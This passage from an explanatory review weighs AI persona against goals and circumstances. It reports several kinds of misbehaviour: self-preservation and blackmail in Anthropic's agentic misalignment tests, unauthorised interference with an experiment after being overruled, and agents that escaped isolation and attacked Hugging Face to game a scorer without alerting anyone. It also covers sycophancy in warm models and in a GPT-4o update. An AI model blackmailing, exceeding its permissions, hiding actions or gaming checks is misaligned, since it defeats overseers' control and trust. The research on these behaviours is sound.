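Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the model is like a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. At the other, the model has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. People in the field call this the shoggoth view, after a monster from horror fiction. In between, the model might enact one human-like character who is pretending to be the Assistant.

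If there is a hidden agent behind the Assistant character, it rarely shows. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the text as part of a computer file, much as a model fresh from pre-training might. But the simple simulator view has trouble with another test, in which a preference that should belong only to the Assistant affected the user's words. The researchers began a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and a harmful one that it dislikes, and left the model to complete the message. The model wrote the result that led to the task it likes 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent of the time. Before post-training, it showed no such preference over many versions of the test.

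The audit by Zeng and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that character explains everything. When they added the evil vector to gpt-oss-20b, the model still refused some requests. In those cases, it wrote in its reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content, then returned to its policy. OpenAI trained this model to consult safety rules before it answers, and the rules still had an effect despite the vector.

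Marks and colleagues also warn that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates. If so, researchers studying internal activity would find familiar human characters and overlook whatever is new. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, which rewards success, without any human text to supply a character. The more developers train assistants this way, the more of their behaviour might come from outside any persona. Marks and colleagues did not notice the theory getting less accurate during 2025, when post-training expanded greatly, but they offer this as an impression, not a measurement.

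They give an example of how a model could go wrong even if none of its personas has a bad character. Suppose a company trains an assistant to keep users talking. The model might learn to switch to whichever persona holds a particular user's attention, flattering one user and arguing with another. The aim of keeping users online would be in the rule that chooses between the personas rather than in any of them, so an evaluator who examined each persona's behavior and internals could find nothing wrong.

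## The case that goals and circumstances matter more

The assistant trained to keep users talking does harm because of its aim, whichever persona it adopts. Some researchers expect most dangerous behaviour to arise this way. They expect what an assistant is trying to achieve, what stands in its way and what it can get away with to predict its conduct better than its persona does. Walter Mischel made a similar argument about people, but the argument about AI starts from what it takes to achieve a goal.

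### Instrumental goals

Suppose a company tells a software agent to increase its garden furniture sales over the next year. The agent can't do this if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has reasons to gather money and access, and to stop anyone from changing its goal. An agent trying to cure a disease would have the same reasons. These aims are called instrumental goals because they are useful for reaching another goal.

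Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives" to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep others from changing their goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the idea more carefully as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people, whether bold or timid, file their tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

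Bostrom also doubts that human differences are a good guide to artificial minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had vastly different personalities, but he considers them very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. This is a fair warning against using human trait scales on an arbitrary AI system. It applies less to today's assistants, which learned from human text and may be much more like people than the systems he had in mind.

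The instrumental convergence thesis establishes only that an agent has a reason to resist interference. The agent will act on that reason only if it notices it and nothing else outweighs it. Bostrom therefore concentrates on hypothetical systems that plan far better than people do. Omohundro defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so developers might be able to counteract it by training a suitable character.

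### Training incentives

A different argument doesn't depend on the AI planning long-term. Developers train assistants partly by reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely if it gets a high score from an automatic scorer. If the scorer can't distinguish a program that works from one that passes the test without working, cheating gets the same score as honest work. Cheating may also be easier, in which case training will strengthen it.

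A pleasant assistant could learn to game its tests and remain pleasant, since its tone doesn't affect its score. A general test of character may also miss this habit, as happened with the cheating model that Wang and colleagues trained.

### The blackmail experiment

The best-known experiment on the effects of goals and threats is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025. The researchers tested sixteen models from several developers in the role of Alex, an AI agent that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. In the main version, the system prompt gives Alex the goal of serving American interests. The emails reveal that the company is adopting a global strategy and that an executive called Kyle will replace Alex that day with a system that supports that strategy. They also reveal that Kyle is having an affair. Honest objections appear to have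 failed, and nobody who could overrule Kyle is available, so blackmail looks like the only way for Alex to keep running.

Nine of the sixteen models blackmailed Kyle in at least 79 of 100 runs. The researchers then tested the threat of replacement and the conflict over strategy separately. In one version, they kept the threat but gave Alex no goal, and according to the emails, the new system had the same priorities. In another, they kept the conflict but guaranteed that Alex would stay in place, and a supposed rival firm that shared Alex's goal asked for confidential blueprints. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of seven models acted harmfully.

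| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leaking blueprints: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

When there was neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anybody, and Llama 4 Maverick was responsible for the only leak, in a single run. This is strong evidence that circumstances can cause such behaviour, because the researchers changed the circumstances but not the models.

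The results fit the theory of instrumental goals less neatly. An agent that cares only about its goal loses little when a system with the same goal replaces it, and Bostrom suggests that for software agents keeping a goal may matter more than surviving. Consistent with this, GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80 per cent to zero when its replacement shared its goal, but Claude Opus 4's fell only from 96 to 86 per cent. Some models wrote that they couldn't verify the replacement's priorities, while others wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes.

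A single model's behaviour also changed with its goal. In the espionage scenario, Claude Opus 4 leaked the blueprints in 2 to 84 per cent of runs, depending on which of eight goals it was given. A questionnaire profile of the unprompted model would have been the same for all eight, so it could not have predicted the difference. However, the goal that produced the 2 per cent rate was to let ethical principles guide all decisions. That comes close to an instruction not to leak, so the comparison has the same weakness as experiments that instruct a model to be careless. Direct prohibitions worked less well than one might expect. When the model faced both pressures, prohibitions cut its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent and its espionage rate from 96 to 75 per cent.

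The absolute rates don't estimate what would happen in a real office, because the researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave and had removed the ethical alternatives. They also placed the affair close to the shutdown plan, which may have made it look like a clue that Alex was meant to use. But suspicion of a test seems to have lowered the rates. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it decided the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it decided it was being tested. Anthropic cautions that such written reasoning may not reflect what determines a model's behaviour.

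### Newer models

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the evaluation. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated a blackmail scenario and an espionage scenario with models from several companies. Every model clearly refused the espionage. On blackmail, the models either refused or ran out of space partway through what looked like a refusal. But developers have known about these scenarios since 2025, and *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test needs harder and less public ones.

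Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote new test scenarios for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one, the head of a project has overruled an AI research agent's ethical objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Claude Opus 4.6, which belongs to the generation with perfect scores on the blackmail test, interfered in 13 runs but told the team each time. Claude Opus 4.7 interfered in only two. Good behaviour on the blackmail test evidently didn't guarantee obedience in this scenario.

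### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, read the agents' written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

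Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw. The test's makers estimate that this is impossible in 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks, and many of the agents had such a task. They began to look for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. Roughly 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

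The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but their doubts rarely stopped them. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human. The attack was also unnecessary, because the agents had worked out early on how to produce the required answers. They didn't submit those answers because they believed the scorer would check how they got them, but OpenAI had not set up any such check.

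An impossible task, an automatic scorer and hundreds of other agents doing the same thing explain much of the behaviour here without reference to temperament. But the incident can't separate the effects of circumstances from those of character, because about 95 per cent of the agents ran on one internal OpenAI model, and another model in the same position might have given up. The incident also doesn't prove that training rewards taught the agents to cheat, because the investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the remaining agents, to classify the motives, and had no time to check its classifications in detail.

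Twenty-one of the 100 agents expressed a wish to help their peers or the group, and elsewhere in the incident some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for others. This motive looks rather like a trait, since in a person it would count towards agreeableness. One researcher raised the possibility that it simply came from training to work with other agents. Whatever its source, it made the attack more effective, so an evaluator should not assume that a cooperative agent is safe.

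### Why models still differ

In the main blackmail scenario, models blackmailed at rates from 0 to 96 per cent, which suggests that circumstances don't determine everything. Some of that spread may come from the scenario's design. Anthropic adjusted the scenario using its own models, and a small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from 0 to 12 per cent. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking models by their results, because they searched for failures in some models more than in others. But it is hard to attribute a gap of 96 points entirely to wording.

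Better evidence comes from training experiments that changed the model and left the scenario alone. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in a longer article also called *Teaching Claude Why*, first asked why Claude 4 had blackmailed people. They concluded that the main cause was not training that had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat without tools. They think that when the model was put in charge of a company's email, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in such stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This counts against training incentives as the explanation of the blackmail, and it fits persona selection well.

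Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of further training:

- They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, one of them the blackmail test, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.
- When the assistant in the training examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.
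- In another experiment, they used documents about the character that Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

The threats and goals in the tests stayed the same, so a change in the model must have caused it to respond differently. The researchers were working on their own company's models. The training taught ethical reasoning and values, not a level of agreeableness or neuroticism. The results therefore support the causal claim for character in a broad sense, but they don't show whether human trait scores measure that character.

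### Dividing the variation

The dispute over whether the model or the situation matters more resembles a problem in statistics. Suppose a researcher runs two models, A and B, 100 times each without a threat and 100 times each with one, and counts the harmful acts.

| | No threat | Threat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Model B | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Average | 15 | 65 | 40 |

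The overall average is 40. The models' averages lie 10 above and below it, and the situations' averages lie 25 above and below it. If these effects added up, model B under threat would score 40 + 10 + 25 = 75, but it scores 80. The extra 5 is the interaction, which means the threat affects B more than it affects A.

To compare the three parts, the researcher squares each effect and adds up the squares over the four cells. The model contributes 4 × 10² = 400, the situation 4 × 25² = 2,500 and the interaction 4 × 5² = 100, out of a total of 3,000. The situation therefore accounts for 83 per cent of the variation and the model for 13 per cent. The difference between the models still matters in practice, because under threat B does harm 80 times and A only 50, and a company choosing between them would want to know that.

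By the same arithmetic, whether the model or the situation "matters more" for the sixteen models Anthropic tested depends on which situations a researcher includes. Across the two blackmail versions with a threat, differences between models account for about 73 per cent of the variation and the change in situation for about 17 per cent. Adding the control version, in which no model blackmailed anyone, raises the situation's share to 48 per cent and lowers the models' share to 30.

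Differences between models could also come from ability, safety training or how readily a model suspects a test, rather than from personality. If they did reflect a general disposition, models that blackmail more should also leak more. Across the sixteen models, the rates of blackmail in the main scenario and of espionage correlate at about 0.46, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.05 to 0.78. Seven of the models are versions of Claude, so the sixteen are hardly independent. One behaviour can also be a poor predictor of the other: Qwen3-235B rarely blackmailed but leaked in 76 per cent of runs.

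If goals and circumstances matter more, two assistants with very different personality profiles, say one warm and anxious and the other cool and blunt, should behave alike when they have the same goals, incentives and opportunities. Those who believe in human traits expect the two to differ, as do those who believe in trained character, if the profiles reflect that character. Sceptics about questionnaires expect the profiles to be uninformative, but they can accept that the assistants differ for other reasons. The spread among Anthropic's sixteen models doesn't settle the question, because those models differed in training history as well as manner. A fairer comparison would give one model two personalities and put both versions under the same pressure.

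## Whether warmth changes how assistants treat users

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute made a similar comparison for warmth. They trained warmer versions of five models, then asked the original and warmer versions the same questions.

Warmth could harm a user in two ways. It might change what the assistant says, for example by making it agree that a worrying symptom is nothing. Or the assistant might say the same thing a cooler one would, but the user might trust it more, check it less and come to depend on it. Researchers can study what an assistant says from its answers alone, but they need human participants to study trust.

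### Training a warmer model

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as how far a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions. Their training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations donated by users. They sampled equally from six categories, including advice, factual questions and refusals, which gave 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They then had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to sound warmer, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, and told it to keep the meaning and facts unchanged.

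The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. They checked that the models had become warmer using a score computed with GPT-2, an older language model. The score measures how much more likely a reply is after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer. The scores levelled off after two passes through the data, so the researchers used the version of each model saved at that point.

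Both versions then answered 500 general knowledge questions, 500 questions about common falsehoods, 500 medical questions and 125 prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o marked their free-text answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human judgements.

The original models gave wrong answers 4 to 35 per cent of the time, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points. All four task averages are below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract, so that range must describe particular combinations of model and question.

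Users often mention their feelings or suggest an answer, so the researchers repeated the questions with such statements added. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals. The figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
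| An emotion (average of happiness, sadness and anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's illustration, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and tells them they are right.

The 11-point figure for false beliefs includes errors that the warm models would have made anyway. They were already about 7 points worse when the user expressed no belief, so extra sycophancy accounts for roughly 4 points and a general loss of accuracy accounts for the rest.

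### Warmth or training?

Further training can damage a model regardless of what it is trained on, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and a mathematics test, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused openly harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, which could mean they left out useful detail, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

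For the most important check, the researchers trained the three largest models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm versions in 79 per cent of the conditions. The training settings were identical for the two open models, but the researchers used a lower learning rate for the cold version of GPT-4o because its training was less stable, so the learning rate could also have affected that comparison.

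This is much stronger causal evidence than a correlation between agreeableness scores and flattery across different companies' products. The researchers changed one model's manner and measured its answers to questions with known solutions, without relying on the model's descriptions of itself. The result supports the causal claim for warmth as a trained style. But the researchers never gave the models a personality questionnaire, so the result is no evidence that an agreeableness score would have revealed the problem.

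The researchers also put the warmth instructions in a system prompt instead of training the models. Accuracy often fell, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than with training. That may help explain why Han and colleagues found that an agreeable persona set by a prompt barely changed sycophancy.

### A challenge to the result

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues disputed the explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training set with about ten times as many ShareGPT conversations and trained three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on a warm version of the replies. They also trained each model on the original replies, a control that the Oxford team did not report.

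The warm models lost accuracy on general knowledge, medicine and common falsehoods in all nine comparisons, which replicates the basic finding. But training on unaltered replies lowered accuracy about as much, by an average of 6.3 points across those three tests and three models, compared with 5.9 for the warm replies. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from a mismatch between training on long, casual chats and testing on short, exact questions.

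Their argument does not explain why the Oxford team's cold models kept their accuracy after training on the same kind of chats. Model size may be the reason. Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), whereas the smallest model in the cold experiment had 32 billion. The small Llama model in the Oxford study was also the only one whose MMLU score clearly fell. Perhaps small models lose accuracy after almost any such training, while larger ones lose it mainly when the training makes them warm. The unaltered replies also came from older versions of ChatGPT, and copying a weaker model's answers could lower accuracy regardless of tone. Training large models on warm, cold and unaltered replies under the same settings would probably settle the question.

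The new study also can't reliably rule out an effect on sycophancy. On its sycophancy test, the three models sided with the user in all but 3.7 to 6.4 per cent of cases before any training, so warmth could hardly have made them more sycophantic.

Some of the study's results count against warmth. Shi and colleagues made a third version of the conversations, in which the tone depended on the subject, and later built a second data set with both a warm and a subject-dependent version. They tested whether each model, under pressure, would contradict what it had said it believed. The test has only 125 items, but the uniformly warm model was less honest than its subject-dependent counterpart in all six comparisons, by 3 to 29 points. The paper's title therefore goes a little too far, since the choice of tone did affect honesty.

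### Keeping the warmth without the errors

The Oxford team does not claim that every way of making a model warm will reduce its accuracy. Its July 2025 preprint was titled *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, but the published paper's title uses the more cautious phrase "can reduce accuracy". One explanation the researchers offer is that models learn to associate warmth with evasion from human writing, because people often soften the truth to be kind. If so, training on examples of kind people who disagree honestly, such as skilled therapists, might teach a model to be warm without being evasive.

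Shi and colleagues trained models to match their tone to the task, using 4,803 examples in which replies were direct for mathematics, firm when a user was seeking agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Accuracy on the three tests above fell much less than it had after training on ShareGPT. Llama avoided siding with the user in 9.6 per cent of answers, up from 3.7 per cent, but still sided with the user about nine times in ten. The models also gained little warmth. Scores on a counselling test rose slightly for two models and fell for the third, and warm training produced the highest empathy rating in 17 of 18 comparisons.

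Prompting models to be warmer gave mixed results. GPT-4o-mini's mathematics score fell from 91.5 to 84.6 per cent as Shi and colleagues made its system prompt warmer in steps. A prompt that asked for warmth only on emotional matters kept the score within about a point of the original. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, a prompt that asked for warmth everywhere raised the mathematics score from 39.0 to 64.6 per cent and halved the medical reasoning score. Shi and colleagues suspect that the long prompt happened to help Llama reason through the mathematics. Testing only one model on one subject could therefore give a misleading picture of how warmth affects performance.

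*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) addresses the related problem that warm models become more willing to help with harmful requests. Cheung and Yang rewrote training conversations so that the user was blunt, sceptical and hard to please (the "low-agreeableness persona" of the title), while the assistant stayed warm and tried to calm things down. When they rewrote only the user's side, the four models they trained became safer but no warmer. When they rewrote both sides, all four became warmer than the originals and complied with fewer harmful requests, though their general knowledge fell modestly.

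This suggests that a model can learn to be warm and still refuse. But Cheung and Yang measured refusals, warmth and general knowledge, and a model that declines to explain torture may still tell a sad user that the Earth is flat. The refusal in their main example is warm but not very honest, because the model claims not to understand what the user means by "torture".

### Less toxic is not more truthful

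A study of the HEXACO personality traits shows possible drawbacks to making assistants less agreeable, a change the warmth experiments might suggest. In *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to be high or low in each of the six traits. The models described themselves accordingly on a HEXACO questionnaire.

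To measure bias, the researchers used 29,246 multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. The questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so the right choice is always "unknown". The score is 0 if a model shows no bias and 100 if every answer follows the stereotype. To measure toxicity, they had the models continue 1,199 provocative openings, and an automatic classifier rated how likely each continuation was to be toxic, from 0 to 100. Another program counted how many continuations sounded positive. The table shows the results averaged over the three models.

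| Trait in the prompt | Bias: low / high trait | Toxicity: low / high trait | Positive text (%): low / high trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.9 / 0.6 | 33.8 / 8.7 | 12.7 / 54.3 |
| Honesty-humility | 1.6 / 0.7 | 13.8 / 12.0 | 67.0 / 41.6 |
| Extraversion | 0.8 / 0.4 | 14.2 / 11.6 | 22.8 / 70.5 |
| Openness | 0.9 / 1.3 | 19.0 / 12.5 | 17.1 / 56.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.5 / 0.7 | 18.1 / 14.6 | 28.8 / 38.6 |
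| Emotionality | 1.6 / 1.2 | 20.7 / 12.5 | 15.4 / 31.7 |
| No trait | 1.0 | 20.2 | 25.4 |

Agreeableness had the largest effect on both bias and toxicity. Low agreeableness raised toxicity in all three models, and high agreeableness more than halved it. Extraversion and openness mostly changed how positive the text sounded. The effects on bias were all small, and the worst average was below 4 on a scale that goes up to 100.

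Some of the fall in toxicity probably wasn't caused by the particular trait. Eight of the twelve prompts clearly lowered toxicity, including those for high and low extraversion and high and low honesty-humility, so having any character to play may have made the models' language milder. Also, a model told to be disagreeable is following an instruction when it writes something hostile, as in the earlier experiments with careless and hostile personas.

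Models told to be low in honesty-humility wrote far more positive text than the original models, and less toxic text, because they flattered. Given an opening about people who call the speaker out for saying stupid things, GPT-4o-mini called such a person an "absolute genius", which the classifier rated as harmless. Wang and colleagues advise against using the trait to reduce toxicity, because the model may insincerely agree with users and lead them into bad decisions. A developer who relied on toxicity scores alone could therefore make an assistant more sycophantic and record the change as a safety improvement.

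### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar has happened in ChatGPT, a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o there on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was meant to improve the model's default personality and make it feel more intuitive. The updated model flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

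In its early explanation, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to a combination of changes. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and launched the model because of the positive results. It has since called this the wrong decision and promised to treat personality and other behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch.

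The Oxford researchers cite the episode as a sign that the trade-off they found already affects real products. The episode shows that a change meant to improve an assistant's personality can make the assistant treat users worse. It is weaker evidence that warmth was the cause, since the reward for pleasing users could have produced both a friendlier tone and more flattery. OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published an experiment that separates their effects.

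### Trust and dependence

Part of the problem is how users respond to warmth. The people who tried the GPT-4o update liked it. Earlier research reviewed in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that warm and competent chatbots persuaded more people to give to charity. Warmth also made people slightly more likely to accept an AI's answer when they were very unsure. Users may not notice this influence. When participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) explained themselves in their own words, only seven mentioned the chatbot's warmth. Four of those seven saw it as a bad thing, one because the chatbot had been cheerful and often wrong.

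In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used activation steering to make five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking". A relationship-seeking model jokes, shows emotion, claims to have had its own experiences and signals that it cares about the relationship. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional, personal topics or British politics.

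The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, and emotional conversations with political ones. The results are averaged over the month, and participants gave all the ratings themselves.

| Participants' rating | Effect of relationship-seeking (points) | Effect of emotional topics (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
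| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |

The personality made people like the assistant more and feel better understood, but they did not find it more helpful. They were also 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended. The personality increased reliance too, but the topic of conversation increased it about three times as much. Reliance here covers wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acting on its advice and using its information. Anyone worried about users' dependence should look at what people use an assistant for as well as how friendly it is.

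Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment, while the strongest version put some people off. The relationship-seeking versions' lead in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Over the same weeks, people became sadder about conversations ending, and their sadness increased faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this combination as wanting something more while liking it less. They found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after the four weeks.

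This is directly relevant to OpenAI's mistake. A short trial or a thumbs-up button captures people's first reactions, which favor a relationship-seeking assistant more than their later ones do. Developers who train on those first reactions will probably overestimate how much people will value that personality a month later.

The trial is good causal evidence because the researchers assigned the personality at random and used the same underlying model throughout. But they changed several behaviours at once, including claims of lived experience, so the results don't isolate warmth. The effect on reliance was small and only just statistically significant, and relying on an assistant is harmless, or even sensible, when its advice is good. The most worrying possibility is that warmth both makes an assistant wrong more often and makes its users less likely to check. The Oxford experiments tested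 the models' errors without users, and the trial's reliance measure doesn't distinguish good advice from bad, so neither shows how often the two effects occur together.

### Personality settings

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users and that people would be able to choose from several default personalities. This makes testing harder, because a safety test of the default assistant may not apply to a personality set through a system prompt. In the Oxford study, a request for warmth in the system prompt reduced Qwen's accuracy by up to 14 points and Llama-3.1-70B's by up to 12 when users stated a false belief.

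OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour at each launch, but did not say in either of its two posts whether it would test every personality separately. Such a test would need to include users who are upset and mistaken, because standard tests of knowledge and refusals missed most of the damage in the Oxford study. It should also account for who chooses each personality, because people who are lonely or sad may be especially likely to pick the warmest one, and sadness was the emotion that widened the accuracy gap most.

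## Whether personality changes decisions about risk and cooperation

AI assistants increasingly act for people as well as talk to them. An assistant that manages a shop's stock has to decide how much to order when sales are uncertain, and one that bargains with a supplier has to decide how much to trust the supplier. Researchers study such decisions with gambles and simple games because they can score every choice exactly.

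### Pricing a gamble

Suppose an evaluator offers a model a 50 per cent chance of winning $100 and asks for the smallest sure payment it would accept instead. That payment is the gamble's certainty equivalent. The gamble pays $50 on average, so a model that answers $50 is risk-neutral, one that answers less is risk-averse, and one that answers more is risk-seeking. When the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave 25 graduate students a set of gambles like this, the median answer to this one was $36.

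Their prospect theory explains why people answer this way. Each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. In the 1992 version, a gain of *x* dollars has the value *x*^α. For typical people α is 0.88, so $100 has a value of about 57.5. A probability of 50 per cent counts as only about 42 per cent, so the gamble is worth 0.42 × 57.5, or about 24.2. A sure gain of $37 has about the same value, and $37 is close to the students' $36.

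Losses have their own sensitivity parameter, β, and are multiplied by λ, which is 2.25 for a typical person. Sensitivity to losses also falls as the losses grow, so people often gamble to avoid a sure loss. The students would pay $42 to avoid a 50 per cent chance of losing $100, which is less than the expected loss of $50.

In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to price 56 gambles, fifteen times each, and fitted these parameters to the answers. Without a personality prompt, the six models they report were close to risk-neutral. The median α ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, and λ from 0.74 to 1.19, so none of them showed human-like loss aversion. GPT-4o priced the example gamble at exactly $50. The two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were less steady.

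This may reflect the models' arithmetic more than their attitude to risk, because the prompt told them to think step by step and the average payout is easy to calculate. It also bears on the prediction claim, because if nearly every model prices gambles the same way, differences between their personality profiles can't predict much about their pricing.

### What openness changed

The researchers then gave each model a personality, using the same adjective lists that Fitz and colleagues later used in their safety tests. They set openness at four levels and measured how the parameters changed. In the human research they cite, more open people take more risk to win money and less risk when they might lose it. The table shows how each parameter correlates with the level of openness. A positive number means the model changed in the same direction as people in that research.

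| Model | Risk-taking for gains | Caution about losses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 (not significant) | −0.34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.06 (not significant) | −0.12 (not significant) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.17 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.33 | −0.19 (not significant) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.51 | −0.32 |

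Only two of the seven models followed the human pattern on both measures. Hartley and colleagues write that advanced models mirror the human pattern while smaller ones lose it, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, the larger Gemini model, showed the opposite pattern on gains. The researchers also varied the other four traits in GPT-4o. None had a significant effect on its sensitivity to gains or losses, although all four have some link with risk-taking in people.

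Even the GPT-4o result could have a simpler explanation. A model that follows the word "unintelligent" in the low-openness prompt may just misjudge the value of gambles. GPT-4o was already risk-neutral without a prompt, and it never became risk-seeking for gains, however open the prompt made it. The correlation may therefore mostly show how far the low-openness prompts moved its choices away from those based on correct expected values.

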